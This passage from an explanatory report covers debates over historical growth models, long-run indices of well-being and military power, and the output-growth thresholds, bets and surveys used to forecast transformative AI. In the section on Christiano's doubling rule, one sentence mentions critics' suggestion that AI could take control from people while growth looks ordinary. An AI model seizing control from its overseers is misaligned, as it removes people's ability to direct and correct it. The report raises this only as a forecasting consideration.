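Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting centuries need not look like a sum of two exponentials, especially because industry spread between countries at different speeds. The arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes had also given population a one-off boost. This is a fair defence of a gradual transition, but it makes the idea harder to test, because almost any path between the old growth rate and the new one would fit.

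They also disagreed about how much weight each period deserves. World output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and has doubled about eight times since. If growth is likely to speed up once every few doublings, as Christiano assumed, the last five centuries contain more than half the evidence. If a break is equally likely in any year, the period before 1500 counts for far more. Garfinkel's unweighted regression follows neither rule exactly, because it counts each observation once, however long its period.

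Christiano accepted that the data for 1 to 1500 CE were mostly unreliable. He had inferred an acceleration by extending growth backwards. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, far more than anyone believes. But if it only doubled between 1 and 1500, that rate gives a 100-fold increase over the same 10,000 years, which is much more plausible. He agreed that nobody had good enough data to know whether growth had been speeding up much before the industrial revolution. He also accepted that a switch from finding food to producing it could cause a real break, though he saw no equally convincing reason for one around 1800.

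Roodman, commenting on the same post, argued that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value. Kremer's version requires B to be about 1, but output reaches infinity on any curve with B above zero. Garfinkel's interval of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes Kremer's value but includes values such as 0.4, which would still mean strong acceleration. Garfinkel called this a "completely valid criticism". He had shown only that the early data do not establish hyperbolic growth, not that growth was steady.

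Roodman's other criticism was that nobody can judge how well a curve fits without stating what kind of errors to expect. If the errors can take any form, every curve fits, because any gap between the curve and the data can be counted as error. For example, if an S-shaped curve fitted to population levels off in 1950, every later observation will lie above it, and this run of errors in one direction shows that the curve has the wrong shape. Kremer had tested his errors for such patterns, but Hanson had not.

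Garfinkel accepted this too, and said that he would have required accurate data to show a B not significantly below 0.5 between 5000 BCE and 1700 CE. The interval he had reported for the old data ended at about 0.5, so the result is inconclusive even by his own standard.

Roodman also conceded that his model could not treat the industrial revolution as ordinary random variation, and that growth might best be described as accelerating in episodes. But he wanted a theory of why the episodes occur. Taken literally, Hanson's sum implies that the economy of 2 million BCE already contained tiny amounts of farming and industry, growing at their modern rates.

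By the end, Garfinkel still leaned towards a single transition but considered the two accounts at least comparably plausible. The evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion. The record since 1500 shows a long acceleration, but the earlier record is too uncertain to show whether that acceleration continued an old trend or began a new one.

More recent work has not produced agreement. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) divides the record into early exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years, and a later hyperbolic period that has now ended. This division fits Garfinkel's view that no single curve covers the whole period since farming began, and Roodman's view that growth later accelerated continuously. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) takes hyperbolic population growth from 1 to 1958 CE as given and explains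 it by the number of ways people can combine existing ideas, but does not test the population figures themselves.

### Another acceleration, and the size of the last one

Rejecting the hyperbolic curve does not make steady future growth much more certain. In the step model, growth has jumped twice, and Garfinkel thought this record alone would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more jump. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* argues that both models allow for a dramatic acceleration this century, though he considers the case somewhat weaker if it relies on the step model. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a third position, in which a forecaster trusts neither model but still gives faster growth some probability because growth has sped up before.

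Roodman pointed out that Hanson's modes could also imply infinite output in a finite time. If each mode lasts for nine doublings and is 144 times as fast as the one before, a mode that doubles output every 2.3 weeks would last about 21 weeks. The next would last about a day, and the one after that about ten minutes. All the later modes together would add little time. But physical limits would stop the sequence, and Hanson expected the economy to reach them within a few decades of the next transition.

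The models differ much more over the size of the industrial revolution. In Hanson's adjustable version, it made growth 144 times as fast, although the economy has never reached the new rate. In his plain sum, growth became 57 times as fast between the farming mode and the latest one. On Roodman's curve, the larger economy accounts for part of the 11-fold acceleration after 1700, leaving a departure from trend of only about 4.4-fold.

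How we would interpret a future acceleration also depends on the model. If world growth doubled to about 7% a year, it would only reach the rate that Roodman's curve implied for 2019. In Hanson's plain sum, where industry grows by 4.7% a year, the same rise would be small compared with any previous change of mode.

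## Indices of health, energy, wealth and military power

Population and output measure the size of an economy, but not how long people lived or how much each person could do. The chart that Open Philanthropy used to illustrate "transformative" change has six broader measures. It came from *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser, 2017), a personal project. How far the gains since the industrial revolution exceed earlier ones depends on the measure, and the chart is not precise enough to date the change to within several decades.

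### Six measures on one chart

Muehlhauser listed seven aspects of human well-being and looked for measures of each that went back to 1000 BCE. He found none for happiness or for social ties such as trust. For health he used life expectancy at birth. For wealth he used GDP per person and the share of people in extreme poverty (living on less than $1 a day, adjusted for the cost of living). The other three measures concern people's power to live as they choose: energy use per person, a society's capacity to make war, and the share of people living in a democracy. War-making capacity stands in for technology in general, since a society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly passengers and freight.

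Muehlhauser used life expectancy and poverty figures compiled by the economist Max Roser, an income series from De Long, and democracy data mostly from Polity IV, a database of government ratings. The energy and war-making series come from the historian Ian Morris and cover only the most developed "core" of the West and of the East at each date.

The last column of the table shows the rise above the pre-industrial peak divided by the pre-industrial range. Muehlhauser made this comparison for life expectancy, and the same calculation works for three other measures.

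| Measure | Area | Range before industrialisation | 2000 | Later rise divided by earlier range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | World | 25–30 years | About 66 years | 7 |
| GDP per person, 1990 dollars | World | $90–$200 | $6,539 | 58 |
| Extreme poverty | World | Nearly everyone | Much lower | – |
| Energy per person per day | Western core | 20,000–32,000 kcal | 230,000 kcal | 17 |
| War-making score | Western core | 0.03–0.35 | 250 | 780 |
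| People in democracies | World | Close to 0% | Much higher | – |

The ratios range from 7 to 780, so the size of the change depends on the measure. This is hard to see in the chart because each line has its own vertical axis, so life expectancy, which a little more than doubled, can climb as high as a war-making score that rose 500-fold after 1800. The income figure also includes De Long's fourfold allowance for better and more varied goods. Without it, income per person would have risen about eightfold since 1800 instead of more than thirtyfold.

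The axes are linear, which makes any quantity growing at a constant percentage rate look flat until near the end. Something that grew by exactly 1% every year from 1000 BCE would have reached only 5% of its final height by 1700 and 14% by 1800. In Morris's energy series, however, the growth rate itself rose. Energy use per person in the Western core grew by 0.17% a year in the eighteenth century, 0.89% in the nineteenth and 0.92% in the twentieth.

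### How Morris scored societies

Morris (2010) wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world. *Social Development* measures each region's ability to "get things done" by four traits: energy use, the size of the largest city (a stand-in for organisation), war-making capacity and information technology. The region with the highest value for a trait in 2000 receives 250 points, and all other scores for that trait are proportional. Americans each used 230,000 kilocalories a day in 2000, counting fuel, raw materials and animal feed as well as food, so one point represents 920 kilocalories. People in north-western Europe each used 38,000 a day in 1800, which gives a score of about 41 points.

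War-making capacity was much harder to score. The standard American rifle of 2000 could fire at least 700 rounds a minute, against 20 to 30 for the British rifle of 1900, but guided bombs and military aircraft had no counterpart in 1900. Morris chose a ratio of 50 to 1 between the two dates, called it a "guesstimate", and thought 100 to 1 just as plausible. For the nineteenth century he chose 10 to 1 but said it could be 20 to 1. War-making capacity therefore rose 500-fold between 1800 and 2000 on his chosen ratios, or 2,000-fold on the higher ones. On a linear chart the two versions would look almost identical, since both lines stay near zero until 1900.

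*Developing Scales of Development* (Currie 2014), a review of Morris's later book on the index, pointed out that the four traits do not really have equal weight, since energy generally supplies 75% or more of the total. In Morris's figures for the West, this is true of every date up to 1800, when energy's share was 82%, but the share was only 59% in 1900 and 28% in 2000. Energy's share fell because Morris set the scale at the levels of 2000, by which time war-making and information technology had grown far more than energy use.

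The choice of base year alters the result, as the choice of base-year prices does in an output index. On Morris's scale, the Western score rose 3.4-fold in the nineteenth century and 5.3-fold in the twentieth. If each trait instead earned 250 points at its Western level of 1900, the score would rise 5.4-fold in the nineteenth century and 33-fold in the twentieth. The total score is therefore a poor guide to how much larger the change was in one century than in another.

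Currie also objected that Morris set some scores by comparing East and West directly, which builds part of the answer into the index. A reviewer in Commonweal (2015) called Morris's book "stunning" but its index "numerology". Currie still considered the broad pattern reasonably safe, because city sizes, which he thought were the best-measured trait, show much the same pattern of which region led. Morris calculated that errors of 20% would change that pattern but errors of 10% would not. These checks do little to test how sharply growth rose, because they concern the comparison between East and West.

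Morris warned that a linear graph misleadingly shows almost no change before 1800. On a logarithmic scale, he saw growth that had been speeding up since the Ice Age, with the last two centuries as an extreme case. This view is closer to Roodman's accelerating curve than to Muehlhauser's single bend. But the Western score was slightly lower in 1700 than in the year 1, so Morris's figures show a very long interruption in this growth.

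### Why the turn appears after 1800

Muehlhauser found that many of the world measures turned upward between 1800 and 1880, although the industrial revolution is conventionally dated from 1760. He suggested that this was because industry took decades to spread beyond Britain and western Europe, and usually took further decades to improve most people's lives in each country. Life expectancy, for example, began to rise in the first industrial countries in the early nineteenth century but stayed low elsewhere.

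Morris's figures for two regions show roughly how much averaging across regions lowers measured growth. Between 1800 and 1900, daily energy use per person rose from 38,000 to 92,000 kilocalories in the Western core, but only from 36,000 to 49,000 in the Eastern core. At its average growth rate for the century, the West would have passed 49,000 in about 1830, some 70 years before the East. A simple average of the two regions grew by 0.65% a year, about a quarter less than the West alone. A true world average would probably have risen more slowly still, because it would include poorer regions.

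Gaps in the data also affect where the bend appears. Morris gives one value per century, so a line joining his values bends at 1800 even if nothing changed until 1850. Polity IV's ratings begin in 1800, and Muehlhauser entered zero for all earlier years. The poverty estimates begin in 1820, and he drew a gently sloping line for the centuries before. He drew another for life expectancy, based on historians' view that it stayed between about 25 and 30 years. The way he filled these gaps partly explains a pattern that struck him, that all six measures turn upward together shortly after 1800.

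In *The Hinge of Human History*, De Long (2023) dates the decisive change to 1870. He begins with the economist John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1847 that machines might not yet have lightened anyone's daily work, and who left the sentence unchanged in the 1871 edition of his textbook. De Long also cites wage estimates by Robert Allen and colleagues. Workers' real wages seem to have been substantially lower in 1870 than in the early eighteenth century in Amsterdam, Milan and Beijing, and perhaps slightly higher in London. Only Leipzig shows a large gain, and De Long suspects that its figures may not measure the same thing throughout. He acknowledges that Clark's estimates for England are more favourable, with wages about 50% higher in the 1860s than a century earlier.

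De Long attributes the difference to three innovations. The submarine telegraph and the iron-hulled ocean steamship allowed industry to spread around the world. The industrial research laboratory turned invention into a routine business, whereas earlier inventors such as Arkwright had each worked in one narrow trade.

De Long's income series gives some support to his later date, 1870. World income per person grew by about 0.8% a year in 1800–1850, 1.7% in 1850–1900 and 2.3% in the twentieth century. These rates include an allowance for better goods, spread evenly over the two centuries. Without it, they fall to roughly 0.1%, 1.0% and 1.6%, and almost all of the acceleration comes after 1850. Figures half a century apart are too sparse to identify 1870 as the turning point.

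The date of the gains affects which industrial revolution appears to have caused them. Open Philanthropy contrasted the huge change that followed the first industrial revolution with the much smaller effects of a "second" one, which historians usually date from about 1870. If De Long is right, many of the gains on the chart began with the second. Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the first was the main cause, and wrote that this was "quite plausibly wrong".

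### Overlapping and missing measures

The six measures overlap, so they provide less evidence than six independent measures would. Poverty figures depend on incomes, and Muehlhauser notes that energy use is closely related to GDP. Morris treats war-making capacity as a function of energy use. Life expectancy and democracy are the least related to the other measures.

Before 1800, one measure could rise without another. Energy use per person in the Western core rose by more than half between 1000 BCE and the height of the Roman Empire, but Muehlhauser quotes the historian Walter Scheidel's conclusion that Rome's economy did not noticeably lengthen its subjects' lives. Such differences are too small to see on a chart scaled to include values for the year 2000.

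Slavery might have followed a different path from the six measures. Muehlhauser thought the share of people who were not enslaved was perhaps the best measure of political freedom, but he could not complete his estimates. The number of states that had abolished slavery follows a similar curve to the six measures, rising very slowly until about 1775 and rapidly afterwards, but the number of enslaved people may not have changed in the same way. In much of northern Europe, serfdom had replaced slavery by the late Middle Ages. In Africa, according to the historian Seymour Drescher, slavery reached its greatest extent in the 1850s and 1860s, well after the chart's upward turn.

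Happiness is even harder to reconstruct. People who now live in conditions like those before the industrial revolution report satisfaction well below average, which suggests that happiness has risen. But people also adapt to their circumstances, and Muehlhauser left the question open.

### Farming: more energy, worse health

Muehlhauser's chart begins in 1000 BCE, so it leaves out the agricultural revolution, but Morris's energy series covers it. In the Western core, energy use per person rose from 5,000 kilocalories a day in 10,000 BCE to 8,000 in 5000 BCE, growth of about 0.01% a year. It reached 31,000 under the Roman Empire.

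Very little of this increase was food that people ate. An adult cannot stay healthy for long on much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day or much more than 3,000. Morris argues that population growth tended to absorb gains in food, as in the Malthusian model, but that energy in other forms, such as fuel and the materials in houses and tools, could keep accumulating. Early farmers could therefore use more energy than foragers even though many of their skeletons suggest that they were shorter and sicker.

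The gain looks even larger when measured by total energy use. If a region's population tripled while use per person rose from 5,000 to 8,000 kilocalories, its total use would rise almost fivefold. By that measure farming was a very large advance, even if the average person's health declined.

Morris used the same distinction to reject Clark's claim that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC, arguing that such comparisons ignore everything except food. Clark's view is easier to defend for diet and Morris's for possessions, but neither view establishes whether farmers were better off overall.

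### What the indices add to GDP

Measures of well-being can show a change that barely affects output. They also allow changes to be compared by size. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a cure for every cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy, about 8% of the 36 years the world gained after industrialisation. He expected AI that could automate most human labour to have a far larger effect.

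These indices can also show a change for the worse, which a measure of technical progress alone cannot. Muehlhauser looked for a decline as large as the gains since 1800 and found none in recorded history. By his estimate, the Black Death killed almost 10% of the world's people without changing the long-run course of any of his measures. He guessed that a catastrophe would have to kill at least 15% before he would seriously worry about a lasting reversal, though global authoritarian rule might cause one with far fewer deaths.

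These indices help little in judging a single year. Life expectancy falls in a pandemic such as that of 1918 and then recovers, so a change in one year may not indicate a lasting trend. Modern governments publish yearly figures for income, energy use and life expectancy, but an annual war-making score would require a new guess every year. Morris made only one guess per century, and he still thought his score for 1900 might be twice as high as it should be.

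## The thresholds that AI forecasts use

People who bet on transformative AI, or score forecasts of it, have to turn "comparable to the industrial revolution" into a number with a deadline. Most have chosen a growth rate for gross world product (GWP). Their thresholds range from 6% to 100% a year, while actual growth is about 3%.

### Ten times today's growth

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed the best-known threshold in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. In a passage quoted by a user called nostramus on the forecasting website Metaculus, she defines transformative AI as software with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory" as the industrial revolution. Cotra reasoned that GWP growth had risen tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The world economy was growing by 2% to 3% a year when she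 wrote, so another tenfold acceleration would mean growth of 20% to 30%. At 20% a year, output slightly more than doubles in four years.

The factor of ten depends on the periods and data used. In Roodman's figures, growth rose from 0.19% a year in 1500–1700 to 0.84% in 1820–1870, a factor of only 4.4. Multiplying today's growth by 4.4 would give a threshold of about 9% to 13%. If the later period is 1870–1913 instead, the factor is 11 and Cotra's threshold hardly changes.

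Her definition also assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so software that is adopted slowly can still meet it. A system could qualify while GWP was still growing by 3% a year, and showing that it did would require an economic model.

*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as actual growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, and examines whether it could happen by 2100. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then a few hundred years to reach 3%. Another tenfold increase would take it to 30%.

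Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested a lower figure in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI and said the real benchmark was 10% growth in the world economy. He argued that people who compare AI to the industrial revolution should expect similar growth. But trend growth in British output during that period peaked at only about 2.3% a year.

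Paul Christiano's 2018 rule concerns how abruptly growth speeds up. He predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano expected AI that could produce growth of, say, 50% a year to appear some years before AI that could produce 100%. He also thought output was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. Critics answer that AI could take control from people while growth was still ordinary, in which case neither doubling would necessarily appear in the statistics.

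### Live questions and a large bet

Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a single forecast. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Christiano's full rule, and 221 forecasters gave it a probability of 57% in April 2025. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) leaves out Christiano's second doubling and sets a deadline of 2050. In October 2025, 92 forecasters gave that version a probability of 43%.

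These two forecasts are inconsistent. The full rule can be met only if output doubles within a four-year period, and both questions should resolve by 2050, so its probability should be no higher than 43%. Many forecasters probably treat the full rule as a question about which doubling would come first if growth accelerated sharply.

Several other questions use Davidson's 30% threshold. The economist Bryan Caplan bet that GWP would not exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Comparing output with its peak excludes recoveries from a slump. If output fell from 100 to 75 and then rose to 101 the next year, it would have grown by 35% that year, but Caplan would not lose the bet.

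Forecasts under this rule vary widely. In December 2024, 37 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product* gave him an 84% chance of winning, implying a 16% chance of explosive growth. Seven months later, a play-money market with the same rule and deadline, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, was at 45%. Another version of *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, with a deadline of 2035, was at 25% in May 2025. News about AI may explain part of the gap, but forecasts this far apart are weak evidence of the true probability.

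Forecasters think explosive growth is more likely when a question assumes human-level AI. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), they gave a 58% chance in October 2025 that world output would grow by at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI.

Forecasts can also use a lower threshold over a longer period. In June 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%* (2020) was December 2052, and forecasters put a 20% chance on a date after 2170. Averaging over ten years reduces the effect of a single good year but doesn't remove it. After nine years of 3% growth, one year of about 37% would bring the average to 6%.

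The most detailed rule covers only the United States. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August 2026 bet in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier.

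The terms of the bet name the official data series and address several ways the figures could be misleading. The bet ends as soon as an official release shows enough growth, and later revisions cannot reopen it. But if the figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the government's third estimate for that quarter. They will count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide the outcome.

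At these odds, the two sides would break even if the chance of such growth were 20%, so MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. MacAskill's side may think it is well above 20%, because even though the stakes rise with inflation, a win would be worth less to them in an economy where nearly everyone had become richer.

| Rule | Growth it requires | Doubling time at that rate |
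|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average on Metaculus | 6% | 12 years |
| Nadella | 10% | 7 years |
| MacAskill and Moll's bet | 15% per person, United States only | 5 years |
| Christiano, first doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra | 20–30%, if people use AI wherever it pays | 2.6–3.8 years |
| Davidson; Caplan's bet | More than 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano, second doubling | 100% | 1 year |

### Definitions that avoid output

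Karnofsky's condition on jobs and wages requires only that AI could do most of the work of 2016 at similar cost. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses a newer definition of this kind for AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This definition requires better performance than Karnofsky's but allows a higher cost, and it leaves out physical work.

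Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone replaced the single threshold with three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could make a practically irreversible change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI could make such a change to most of the important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign of it would be a widespread rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI could also cause radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that had seemed permanent. Only this level corresponds to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

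A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however much will, knowledge and resources it had. This criterion separates lasting effects from a temporary boom, which none of the growth thresholds in the table do. It also makes the levels hard to use in a bet, because the parties would have to agree on which changes nobody could undo. All three levels refer to AI's potential, so a system could qualify before it had changed anything.

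Other forecasters compare AI directly with past inventions. The writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks technologies by their impact on society, with credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. A 2025 episode of the podcast SuperDataScience also places the printing press and the industrial revolution at Level 9.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a 24% chance that AI would be at Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of Level 10. The combined 35% is perhaps the closest thing to a forecast of transformative AI in Karnofsky's original sense. But as with his wording, two people could look at the same world in 2040 and disagree about which level AI had reached.

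The panel was more confident about the ability test. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, gave a median date of 2047.

### Growth and AI's abilities in 2026

AI's abilities have recently improved much faster than economic output. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. When the institute's survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that any model could complete 80% of the time were about 1.5 hours long. By 8 May, METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and found that it could complete tasks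 of 3.1 hours at the same success rate. The median expert in the survey had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

US output has shown no comparable change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports average growth of 2.4% a year for 2021–2025, with TFP growing by about 1.0%. The panel in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expected growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to US GDP in 2025. That is a large effect for one technology, but it comes from spending on AI rather than from productivity gains through its use.

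A model by economists at Anthropic's research institute helps to explain the gap. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, let AI's effect depend on m, the share of work that AI can usefully affect, d, the share of that work in which people actually use it, and a, the productivity gain in logarithms. Labour earns 60% of income, so the rise in TFP is roughly

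0.6 × m × d × a.

In the middle scenario for mid-2026, m is 0.14, d is 0.10 and a is 0.35, so the formula gives 0.3%. TFP normally grows that much in about four months, so the effect would be very hard to detect in national statistics. The values of m and d are rough, since m comes from records of how people used Anthropic's own model and d comes from surveys of firms. But the formula shows how a large advance in AI's ability can have a small effect on output while people use AI for only about 1% of their work.

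### What economists and the public expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year both in 2025–2029 and in 2045–2049. This rate is slightly above most official projections and far below every threshold in the table.

They also asked for forecasts under a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows the median forecasts for yearly growth.

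| Group | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

AI in the rapid scenario would come close to meeting Karnofsky's condition on jobs and wages. Yet the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% two decades later, about a sixth of Cotra's lower figure and less than the 4.1% that the United States averaged in 1951–1973. If these economists are right, AI could pass the ability test for transformative AI without ever passing the growth test.

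The economists were very uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario, with median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of 1% and 7% a year for 2045–2049. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises their reasons: electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, populations are ageing, and power plants and data centres take years to build. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts stressed scientific breakthroughs, and some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a different world.

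Davidson found similar caution in an earlier survey, in which every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. He gave it limited weight because nobody had asked those experts about advanced AI or unlikely outcomes. Karger and colleagues did ask about both, and most economists still forecast growth within the historical range. A failure to consider advanced AI therefore can't fully explain these economists' caution, though few of them have experience forecasting the effects of anything like it.

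### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues described what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030, but did not attach probabilities to their scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI handles about half of the work that cognitive occupations did in 2025 and more than doubles productivity in that work.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | GDP in 2030, compared with 2024 | Growth in the year to 2030 | TFP growth |
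|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | +12.7% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Modest | +1.6% | +14.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | +22.1% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | +49.3% | 15.4% | 7.3% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than in an imaginary economy that has no AI and grows by 2% a year. That is 40% higher than GDP in mid-2026.

The growth rate needs a similar adjustment because Korinek and colleagues measure growth as a change in logarithms, and 15.4% on that scale is an ordinary increase of 16.6%. After allowing for population growth, this would be just enough for MacAskill's side to win its bet in early 2030. It would fall short of Cotra's 20% and Christiano's four-year doubling. Both thresholds also concern world output, which would rise less unless growth in other countries sped up too.

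The result is sensitive to how quickly the economy can add computers and other capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the return on capital increases its supply by about 3%. GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% above the no-AI path if supply rose by only 1%, and 43% above it if investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. Members of the public who forecast growth directly, in Karger and colleagues' survey, expected a five-year average of 2.4%. The averaging explains part of the difference. People may also fail to work out what their expectations about AI imply for the economy, or the model's estimate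 of the effect may be too high.

### Why growth might explode

Davidson mainly argues that AI could restore the feedback between population and ideas that Kremer described. That feedback ended around 1880, when richer parents began to have fewer children. If AI could replace human workers in both production and research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

Replacing workers also changes the effect of investment. Capital grows each year by

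(share of output invested) × (output per unit of capital) − (depreciation).

Suppose a country invests a quarter of its output, owns capital worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of that capital each year. Its capital then grows by 0.25 / 3.5 − 0.05, or about 2% a year. Capital can't grow much faster for long, because adding machines without adding workers lowers the output of each machine. If machines could do all the work, this limit would disappear, and better technology would make every machine more productive. A fourfold rise in output per unit of capital would bring growth to about 24% a year, even if the country invested the same share of its output.

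Davidson found that many standard growth models predict explosive growth once capital can substitute for labour this well. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues summarise, put the chance of explosive growth this century at about one half if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

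### Why it might not

Doubters answer that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest. A factory with free design work and free accounting still needs someone to install the machines. In the production formula that Korinek and colleagues use, a 1% fall in a task's relative price raises the amount of it that people buy by only 0.5%. If AI reduced the cost of some tasks to nothing, and those tasks had made up a share x of all spending, output from the same labour and capital would rise by a factor of

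1 / (1 − x)².

Free automation of 30% of the economy would therefore double output once. If the doubling were spread over twenty years, output would grow an extra 3.5% a year, and growth would then return to normal. Automating half the economy would raise output fourfold, and automating 90% would raise it a hundredfold.

Physical tasks also limit research, so in the extreme scenario AI raises the stock of ideas in 2030 by only 0.6%. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. It also leaves out robots that could take over physical work, which is largely why their scenarios end in 2030.

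Daron Acemoglu is the most sceptical of the economists Karger and colleagues discuss. He estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the near term, and argues that most of the tasks AI can now affect are of low value or too hard to automate reliably. His estimate applies to limited adoption of existing kinds of AI, so it doesn't contradict Davidson's claim about systems that could replace nearly all workers.

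The dispute is therefore largely about how much work will remain for humans, and for how long. The bottleneck argument is strong for the next few years, when most physical work will probably still need people. It is much weaker for 2100, because output in the formula can rise enormously as x approaches one. Faster progress in AI would not necessarily make the two sides agree. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economic effects of highly capable AI contributed more to the differences between experts' long-run forecasts than disagreement about how soon it would arrive.

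## Testing the thresholds on past revolutions

Britain's industrial revolution should pass any growth rule used to judge whether AI has matched the industrial revolution, but Britain's growth fell short of every threshold between 10% and 30%. Whether it passes the rules that compare growth with an earlier rate depends on the earlier period chosen.

### The rules applied to Britain

The table applies several types of rule to the trends that Crafts and Mills fitted to British output up to 1913. It leaves out the plague years of 1348 to 1352.

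| Rule | British trend | When Britain passes |
|---|---|---|
| Total output grows by 10%, 19% or 30% a year | Growth peaks at 2.27% in 1857 | Never |
| Output per person grows ten times as fast as before 1663 | From 0.03% to 0.84%, and later 1.03% | From 1663 |
| Output per person grows ten times as fast as in 1707–1822 | From 0.27% to 1.03% | Never |
| Total output grows ten times as fast as in 1477–1781 | From 0.60% to 2.04% | Never |
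| Trend growth in output per person rises | Two upward breaks | 1663 and 1822 |
| Trend growth in total output rises | Two upward breaks | 1476 and 1781 |
| Output per person reaches twice its 1760 level | Slow growth until 1822 | About 1873 |
| Total output reaches twice its 1760 level | Faster growth from 1781 | About 1809 |

Britain's industrial revolution falls far short of the fixed thresholds. At its fastest trend growth, British output took about 31 years to double, while the slower of Christiano's two doublings takes four. World output has never come close either, since its growth peaked at about 5% a year in the 1960s. Cotra and Davidson chose their thresholds to represent an acceleration beyond today's growth, so they would not have expected Britain to meet them. But this also means that nobody can check these thresholds against a past transition.

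Britain passes the tenfold rule when growth in output per person is compared with the rate before 1663, but it passes a century too early, because growth was already 28 times that rate in 1663–1707. The baseline is also very uncertain: its 95% interval runs from 0.00% to 0.06%, so growth after 1822 could have been any multiple of the old rate from 17 upward. For total output, the rule can't be applied with the period between the plague and 1476 as the baseline, because trend growth was −0.15% a year and a multiple of a negative rate has no useful meaning.

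The break test finds no break in output per person between 1760 and 1800, the conventional dates of the Industrial Revolution. It does find one in total output in 1781, when growth rose by 1.44 percentage points, but it also finds one in 1476, when growth rose by 0.75 points. Historians do not count the 1476 break as an industrial revolution. A minimum size of one percentage point would exclude it and keep 1781, but would also exclude the 1822 break in output per person, which was 0.76 points.

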